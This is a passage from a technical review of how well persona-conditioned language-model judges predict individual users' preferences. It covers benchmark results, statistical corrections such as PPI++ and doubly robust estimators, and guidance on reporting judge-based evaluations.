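GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as widely used but relatively simple. Still, a larger comparison is consistent with their results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. They were also too cooperative, which raised the agents' success rates above those with real people.

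### Dissatisfaction that judges didn't predict

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* asked people what was wrong, whereas PRISM-X asked for an overall preference. It studied a tool that reads papers a researcher has chosen, infers a profile, proposes ways to tailor a report and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers used the tool on their own questions and gave 1,044 judgments.

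The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Their complaints about the rest included nine common errors that the tool's automatic evaluation had missed. Profiles misdescribed a researcher's field or applied something true of one paper to the whole person. Proposed changes were too narrow, and reports were too vague. In 12.8% of the profile statements that researchers disliked, the tool had attributed a general habit of the field, such as listing a paper's contributions, to the individual. This error resembles a group prototype, but the tool made it, not the judge.

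To test whether judges could have caught these errors, the researchers matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked. Always predicting "satisfied" is then right two-thirds of the time. Four judges saw what the user had seen, along with a definition of the error and six examples. None did significantly better than this rule on any of the nine errors. The test can't rule out small gains, because users disliked only about 280 outputs and the researchers tested each type of error separately. But it does show that a judge with plenty of information about a user can still fail to predict what that user will dislike.

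According to the same paper, researchers rarely run such a check. Of 31 papers on personalization from a leading language-technology conference in 2025, 17 used model judges. Ten of those 17 tested whether the judges were reliable, and only two of the 31 included studies with real end users.

Zhang and colleagues compared ratings of personalized responses from more recent judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with those of three human annotators. The best judge's correlation with the human ratings was about 0.37, and the open-weight judges' correlations were very low.

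The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. If the best judge's 0.37 is its correlation with their average rating, the judge was not far behind a human stranger, since a fourth annotator like the other three would have reached about 0.44. Agreement was low because the annotators were strangers who had to guess what someone else would like, and Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally be the judge.

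The models also treat too many facts about a user as relevant, which is a clearer fault. In one case, a small Qwen model treated a user's creativity as relevant to answering a simple factual question, on the grounds that the explanation could connect to creative processes. A judge that does this would reward responses for using facts that make no difference to the user.

### Recognizing when a response ignores the user

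In *PERSEVALBENCH*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite fault. They generated 403 scenarios in which a user's earlier conversations contain information that may or may not apply to a new request. In one, the user first insists on an online-only option and later asks for a hybrid one. Each scenario has one response that uses the history correctly and one with a deliberate error. The judge must classify a response as correct, as underusing relevant information, or as using information that shouldn't apply.

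Two people did the same task on 100 scenarios. They recognized 94.4% of the responses that underused relevant information, while the best judge with published results, Kimi K2.5, recognized 63.9%. Across the full benchmark, judges labelled 26.6% of the responses that underused information as overusing it. A developer who followed those verdicts would make the system less personal when the user wanted it to be more personal.

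People recognized only 56.3% of the responses that overused information, while Kimi K2.5 recognized 70.0%. But the model also found fault with 26% of the correct responses, compared with 5.5% for people.

The false alarms matter because a judge that always answered "overuse" would be credited with recognizing 67.7% of all errors, more than any judge with published results, even though it would reject every correct response.

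When judges scored responses one at a time, they gave the correct response the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. When they saw both responses side by side, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. This favours side-by-side comparison, though the verdict doesn't show what is wrong with the losing response.

The benchmark measures whether a judge understands how a user's history should affect a response. Liu and colleagues decided in advance how the history should be used, and independent annotators agreed with 86.3% of those decisions. No real user had a stake in the answers, so a judge could do well on the benchmark and still not know what a particular person enjoys.

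### Models from late 2026

Recent tests of persona-conditioned judges have mostly measured consistency or obedience to the persona. Neither shows that the judge agrees with real people.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna as its judge and sampled four choices for each prompt. All four agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts. Swapping the labels on the two answers had little effect on the judgments, which is a clear improvement on the position bias in PRISM-X, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. But a judge that relied on a group prototype could be just as consistent.

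Other judges still depend heavily on presentation. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reports that between 16.5% and 36.3% of verdicts changed with the order of the responses, and it excludes those cases from its results. For one persona, rewording the description raised the share of such cases from 49.4% to 73.4%. The remaining verdicts were more stable, and five of six reported preference reversals survived the rewording. The paper leaves open whether human users would agree with any of them.

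*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested whether 20 configurations of frontier models act on the traits in a synthetic persona, and the best did so in 84.7% of cases. This shows that current models can follow a description. But a thrifty person sometimes buys on impulse, so a simulated user that is thrifty every time may be a caricature.

A judge can also mispredict a user by drawing on facts the user doesn't know. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) gave models personas with little knowledge of a subject and told them that the persona had never heard of a real product or remedy. In 96 questions on each of two model services, the persona never claimed to know it. Yet in a separate rating test, models rated favourable real items 0.32 higher on average than invented items with similar names, so the ratings drew on facts that the described user couldn't have known. This error is unrelated to exaggerating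 a group.

Wang, Shan and Ku compared a late-2026 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with real survey respondents, but the model predicted their survey answers, not their preferences between responses. So developers shouldn't treat the accuracy figures from GPT-4 and GPT-4o as estimates for current judges, and a developer who wants to use a current model has to compare its judgments with those of users.

### Telling caricature from other errors

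Most of these studies show that judges predict individuals poorly. Few of them measured anything that would reveal flattening or caricature.

| Study | Evidence of poor prediction | Evidence on flattening or caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Wrong about 27% of PRISM choices and 37% of OpinionQA choices | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Favourite matched in 40.1% of trials at best | Much less variety in simulated users' messages |
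| *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* | No better than always predicting "satisfied" | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correlation of at most about 0.37 with strangers' ratings | Judges treat too many facts about a user as relevant |
| Liu and colleagues | Missed at least 36% of responses that ignored the user | None |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | No reliable gain over a person's usual verdict | Lower accuracy for people who depart from the consensus |

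The evidence in the last column is indirect. In PRISM-X, the loss of variety was in what simulated users wrote, across all participants, so it doesn't show that their rankings varied too little within a demographic group. Treating too many facts as relevant could lead a judge to exaggerate group differences, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare groups. The *PERSONAJUDGE* result comes closest to showing reliance on a prototype, but the judge had no demographic labels, so any prototype it used represented an average annotator.

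Low accuracy always has possible explanations other than caricature. The persona may leave out what determines the person's choice, the judge may favour the first response it reads, or the person's verdict may change if asked again. A developer who assumes caricature might remove demographic labels from the prompt when the problem is the order of the responses.

The PRISM-X data could help separate these explanations, because Kirk and colleagues released the simulated rankings together with the human ones. For each system, an analyst could compare the gap between older and younger participants' average rankings with the same gap among their simulated counterparts. A wider gap among the simulated users would be evidence of caricature. Rankings that varied less among simulated users of one age group than among the human participants of that age would be evidence of flattening, once the analyst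 had allowed for the position bias. With about 500 participants, the comparison would work for large groups such as men and women but would be too imprecise for most smaller groups.

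## Correcting scores and designing evaluations that depend less on the judge

An evaluator can still use scores from a judge that makes systematic errors. If some of the users also give their own verdicts, the evaluator can measure the judge's average error and subtract it from the scores.

### Subtracting the average error

Suppose a judge predicts that 70% of a system's users are satisfied. The evaluator picks 200 users at random and asks them whether they are. The judge predicted 72% for this sample, but only 60% say yes. The judge's prediction was 12 points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all users is 70 − 12, or 58%.

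The estimate is 2 points below what the sampled users reported because the judge rated them 2 points above users in general. That adjustment makes sense only if the judge can tell satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. Fiedler describes a version, called PPI++, that gives the adjustment a weight λ:

corrected share = users' share + λ × (judge's share for everyone − judge's share for the sample)

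The result is 58% with λ = 1 and 60% with λ = 0. Because the sample is random, the bracketed term averages zero over repeated samples, so any fixed weight λ gives the right answer on average. The best weight is the one that gives the narrowest margin of error.

The table compares two judges that both predict that 72% of the sample is satisfied. The better judge counts all of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones as satisfied. The weaker judge counts 88% of the satisfied users and 48% of the dissatisfied ones as satisfied. The margins are at the 95% confidence level, assuming that the judge has scored a very large number of users.

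| Estimate | Judge right about 88% of users | Judge right about 74% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Users' answers alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 |
| Full correction, λ = 1 | 58% ± 4.5 | 58% ± 6.9 |
| Best weight | 58.3% ± 4.4 (λ = 0.83) | 59.0% ± 6.1 (λ = 0.48) |

Giving the weaker judge full weight makes the estimate slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. At its best weight, the judge improves precision as much as adding about 47 users would.

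All of this depends on the sample being random. If the judge's scores are 12 points too high for people who answer surveys and 25 points too high for people who don't, subtracting 12 from every score still leaves the second group's scores 13 points too high. Keeping only the cases where the judge is certain causes the same problem, because it changes which users are included.

### Each group and each system needs its own correction

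A correction that is right overall can be badly wrong for a group. Suppose that 40 of the 200 sampled users are retired.

| | Judge's prediction | Users' answers | Prediction minus 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 retired users | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| 160 other users | 70% | 65% | 58% |
| All 200 | 72% | 60% | 60% |

After the correction, retired users still appear to be the more satisfied group, but they are actually much less satisfied than the other group. The only way to discover this mistake is to collect answers from retired users themselves. Forty answers give a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 90 answers.

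The judge's error also differs between systems. In the example of systems P and I, the judge that predicts style A for everyone overrates P by 40 points and underrates I by 24. An evaluator who measured the error on P alone and used it to correct I's score would lower that score from 56% to 16%, when the true score is 80%.

Reusing a correction across systems saves on expensive human verdicts but can make scores less accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects scores using the judge's error rates, meaning how often it approves bad responses and rejects good ones. An evaluator could measure these rates once if they were the same for every system. Fiedler tested a case where they differ, using two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. The raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with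 shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction increased the error because its formula divides by a measure of judge quality, which magnifies any mismatch in error rates when quality is low.

PPI++ with separate human labels for each model ranked the models correctly but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, three times its true size. When a judge is this poor, separate corrections are safer than a shared one, but they don't guarantee an accurate result.

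### When the people who answered differ from the users

Evaluators often can't get a random sample. They may have ratings from young crowdworkers but want to know what older users think, and some of the people they invite won't finish. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step estimator for this situation.

1. Train a rating model on the people who answered. It predicts a person's rating from their recorded traits, the content and the rating that a persona-conditioned judge gave on their behalf. Apply it to the users of interest and average the predictions.
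2. Train a reweighting model. It gives each answer a weight, which is higher if that kind of person and content is more common among the users of interest than among the people invited, and higher again if such people seldom finish.
3. For everyone who answered, subtract the predicted rating from the real one. Multiply these residuals by the weights, average them over everyone invited (counting zero for people who didn't answer), and add the result to the average from step 1.

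Written as a formula, with m for the predicted rating, y for the real one and w for the weight:

estimate = average of m over the users of interest + average of w(y − m) over the people invited

The method is called doubly robust because it can work if either model is good. In an invented example, 80 young people and 20 retired people answer, while the system's real users are half young and half retired. Satisfaction is 70% among the young and 40% among the retired, so the true figure for users is 55%, but simply averaging the answers gives 64%.

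| Rating model | Weights | Step 1 | Step 3 adds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 70% young, 40% retired | Wrong: 1 for everyone | 55% | 0 | 55% |
| Wrong: 70% young, 80% retired | Right: 0.625 young, 2.5 retired | 75% | −20 | 55% |
| Wrong: 70% young, 80% retired | Wrong: 1 for everyone | 75% | −8 | 67% |

When the rating model is right, the residuals average zero in each group, so bad weights do no harm. If the model is wrong, correctly weighted residuals from the 20 retired people cancel its mistake exactly.

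If both models are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors. In the last row it is 0.2 (the retired share of the answers) × 1.5 (the error in their weight) × 40 points (the error in their predicted rating), or 12 points. Halving both models' errors would cut it to 3. Two mediocre models may therefore be enough. Formally, the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√N as the number of users N grows. The persona rating is only one input to the rating model, so the model can learn to ignore it if it is useless.

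Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on 1,000 PRISM conversations and on DICES, a dataset in which people of varied backgrounds rated the safety of chatbot conversations. They varied how far the raters and conversations differed from the target, how many raters dropped out and how good the persona ratings were. Coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true average, so it should be about 95%.

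| Method | PRISM, error on a 1–100 scale | PRISM, coverage | DICES, error on a 1–4 scale | DICES, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the persona ratings | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Average of the available ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Recalibrated version of PPI++ | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The PRISM test is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because GPT-5 produced the ratings that stood in for human ones. The researchers made the persona ratings by adding errors to those, so the 10-point error in the first row largely reflects the errors they added. DICES has real human ratings, 25 for each of 300 conversations, although the researchers simulated the dropout. PPI++ was also only about one point off on PRISM. Its main failure there was that its interval was too narrow, because the method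 assumes a random sample.

Coverage depends heavily on how the weights are learned. An evaluator can estimate how common each kind of person is and how likely they are to finish, then divide the first by the second, but this ratio becomes unstable when the chance of finishing is small. Coverage on DICES was only 32% with this approach, compared with 86% for a version that learns the ratio directly.

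The estimator also assumes that people with the same recorded traits rate the same content in the same way in both populations. Suppose the retired people who volunteer are mostly former engineers and the retired users mostly aren't. If the evaluator recorded only that they were retired, reweighting can't correct for the difference. The assumption also fails if dissatisfied people are more likely to quit than satisfied people with the same traits. Every kind of user must also have some chance of being among those who answer. Demographics explain so little of how people rate text that unrecorded differences could be large, and the evaluator can't detect them from the ratings already collected. Ratings from even a small random sample of the real users would provide some check.

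### Sending human raters where the model fails

A fixed number of human ratings is more useful if the evaluator collects them where the model is least reliable. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used this idea in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* to estimate each demographic group's average rating. They had 1,000 human ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments were, but limited their procedure to 200 ratings per task.

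The procedure starts with human ratings chosen at random. A second model then learns to predict, from the rater's demographics alone, how far the language model's rating will be from the person's. Later batches draw more heavily on raters with large predicted errors, and the second model is updated after every batch. Each human rating is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that the groups sampled more heavily don't distort the estimates.

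The table shows GPT-5.2's results on offensiveness over 20 trials, as the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with a persona | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Model alone, with a few rated examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| Correction from 200 random ratings | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Correction from 200 directed ratings | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

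Nearly all the improvement comes from simply having human ratings. Directing the ratings lowered the error for the oldest group by 0.4 points and tripled it for the youngest. On politeness, the oldest group's error fell more, from 13.6 to 11.2, but the average error across all three groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the groups that models represent worst, and don't claim it is better overall.

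Even that depends on which groups the procedure selects. It raised the number of offensiveness ratings from people over 50 from about 22 to 26, but lowered the number from Black raters from 9 to about 7. An evaluator who plans to publish a result for a particular group should therefore set a minimum number of ratings from that group and use directed sampling only for the rest of the budget. In simulations, directed sampling beat random sampling only when the budget covered at least a fifth of the items, and it helped most when the poorly modelled group was under 10% of the total.

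### Making the preferences random

All these methods need real users. The APM benchmark of Spohn and colleagues needs none, because it gives simulated users random preferences. A hidden table C turns a user's traits, such as enthusiasm, into preferences about qualities of a response, such as persuasiveness. To calculate the system's reward, the benchmark multiplies the user's preference for each quality by the judge's score for that quality, then adds the results.

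The benchmark rests on a theorem. Ignoring the user's history earns an expected reward of exactly zero, whatever the judge, under two conditions:

- every entry in C averages zero over the random draws
- C is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the response

Each term in the reward is an entry of C multiplied by a trait and a score. The entries of C average zero and are independent of the trait and the score, so each term also averages zero. A judge that gives every response 9 out of 10 for persuasiveness therefore adds 9 points as often as it subtracts them. By the same argument, a system gains nothing from reading the history and then relying on a stereotype, since the stereotype is also independent of C.

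If a user's preferences are as likely to be exactly reversed as not, two systems that both ignore the history each win head-to-head comparisons half the time, with ties split evenly.

Spohn and colleagues tested the idea on the model they had told to pretend that it knew the user. When a judge with no user information rated how personalized the responses were, the model's average score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. With randomly reversed scores for individual qualities, the average barely changed, from 5.52 to 5.42, where 5.5 is neutral.

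The theorem doesn't ensure that the judge is accurate. If the judge gave 9 to every response, a system that knew each user's preferences perfectly would also average zero. The guarantee also holds only on average over tables, so any single table can favour a system by luck. The researchers used ten tables.

After training on 4,000 users, the best method served 1.79 users better for each one it served worse. With 500 users, the ratio was 1.23. The same model reached 2.88 when it was explicitly given the user's strongest preference, so most of its shortfall came from missing information about the user.

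These results don't show that real users would be satisfied, because a language model wrote the users' messages and the users' preferences cover only ten qualities chosen in advance. The random table removes true patterns along with false ones. If beginners really do want more explanation, a system that has learned this should get credit for it with real beginners, but it gets none here. The best personalization method also cut the larger model's accuracy on a test of age stereotypes from 93% to 79%.

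### Repairing predictions about individuals

Correcting scores fixes their average but doesn't improve the judge's predictions about individual users. In the example of P and I, the corrected scores can be exactly right while the judge still predicts style A for all 40 users who want B. Subtracting 12 points from every user's predicted chance of satisfaction also fixes the average, but it leaves the users in the same order, so it doesn't help the evaluator identify which of them are unhappy. Better predictions about individuals require a more informative persona or a judge trained on people's own ratings.

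A model can be trained to predict the distribution of a group's responses or the responses of each individual. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a contest that scored these two kinds of prediction separately, on tasks such as rating how sarcastic a reply is.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges on the distribution of human ratings instead of a single verdict. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) pursues the same aim without changing the judge's weights. It uses individual annotators' ratings to train a small add-on that adjusts the judge's internal state at one layer. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the average gap between predicted and human distributions across 14 benchmarks fell from 0.565 to 0.352, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and about 0.83 means no overlap. Retraining the judge's weights did slightly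 better, at 0.338, but required training 88 times as many parameters.

A much simpler fix, adjusting the judge's output probabilities to fit human ratings without touching its internals, reduced the gap to 0.377, which is 88% of the improvement from the more complex fix. An evaluator with a few hundred rated items could try the simpler one first.

Judges that better predict the distribution of human ratings also reduce the number of human ratings needed for correction. On two benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues combined the adjusted judge with human ratings for 10% of the items. The resulting estimates were as precise as those from 38% to 39% more human ratings without the judge, while the unadjusted judge helped little or made the estimates worse. But the adjustment transferred poorly from one benchmark to another, so a new task needs new ratings. It also predicts ratings for the annotator pool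 as a whole, with no information about who is answering.

A model needs data from a particular person to predict how that person will label something. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model ten of an annotator's past labels and had it predict the next. Adding up these individual predictions gave distributions that were competitive in the LeWiDi contest. An accurate model of individuals can therefore yield a usable distribution for the group, but individual labels can't be recovered from a group distribution.

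Results on PRISM show that a gain in accuracy can be misleading. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge given participants' demographics picked the preferred response 54.2% of the time, while a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to score responses, reached 63.4%. In *PEBS* (2026), a smaller reward model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants was right 64.0% of the time for 278 people outside its training data. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 72.8% from Dong and colleagues, because the tests use different comparisons. A model trained on pooled choices is more accurate than the persona-conditioned judge, but it gives everyone the same verdict. It therefore flattens the differences between users completely, and it would rank the wrong system first in the example of P and I.

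Demographic-expert models are designed to preserve differences between groups. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a network that selects two or three of its specialized parts for each rating, based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. On toxicity, with 17,172 annotators, it had the lowest error for every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients. On chatbot safety, where demographics hardly affected the ratings, an ordinary fine-tuned Llama model did better.

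One would expect that pattern if the specialized parts help only where groups really differ. In four of the five datasets, at least 85% of the test annotators had also appeared in training, so the pattern doesn't show that the network could predict a new user. Xu and colleagues warn that the network's outputs may reflect group tendencies more than individual preferences.

They also tried filling gaps in the training data with ratings from persona-prompted models. The best of these models predicted real ratings better than always guessing the average on three datasets and worse on two. Adding its ratings improved the network on offensiveness and safety but not on doctors' communication, where ratings depend heavily on personal experience. Random personas helped more than carefully selected ones, so the benefit may have come more from the amount of data than from the perspectives the personas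 were meant to add.

### Deciding how far to rely on the judge

The right amount of human data depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from the score.

1. **Decide whether the score is about one person or an average.** Choosing a response for a user, or rewarding a system during training, requires a prediction about one person, and correcting the average doesn't help. Use the judge for this only if it beats the simple baselines on held-out verdicts from comparable users. Otherwise, ask the user.
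2. **For an average, ask a random sample of users about every system in the comparison.** If a random sample is impossible, record the traits most likely to matter, use the doubly robust estimator, and test its assumption on whichever real users can be reached.
3. **Set a minimum for each group whose result will be published.** A margin of 10 points either way takes up to 96 people, or about 70 if the judge adds as much precision as in the best case above. If nobody from a group has answered, leave its score out, because persona ratings can't fill the gap.
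4. **Check whether the judge adds anything.** If its best weight is close to zero, drop it and report the users' answers.
5. **Use the judge alone only to decide which versions to test with users.** A judge that favours the majority's style will screen out versions that serve everyone else, so include a few that it ranked low.

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting judge-based results. Adapted to persona-conditioned judges, it calls for the following:

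- the judge's raw score, the users' own figure and the corrected score, with the method of correction
- how the evaluator chose the users, and how many answered and dropped out, for each system and group
- how often the judge wrongly approved and wrongly rejected responses, separately for each system and group, with margins of error
- what the interval covers: the choice of users, the human sample, repeated runs of the judge, or all three
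- the exact persona and the form of the judge's answer
- when the users gave their verdicts

The timing of the verdicts matters because a correction can only align the judge's score with the verdicts the evaluator collected. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's immediate preferences may reward sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may not serve them over months or years. A score corrected with verdicts given minutes after a conversation is therefore evidence of what users preferred at the time, not of whether the conversation served them in the long run.

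Fiedler's last rule is to weaken the claim when the checks go badly, instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. If the judge scores one system 10 points higher but the users' answers don't establish which system ranks higher, the evaluator should report that the ranking is uncertain.
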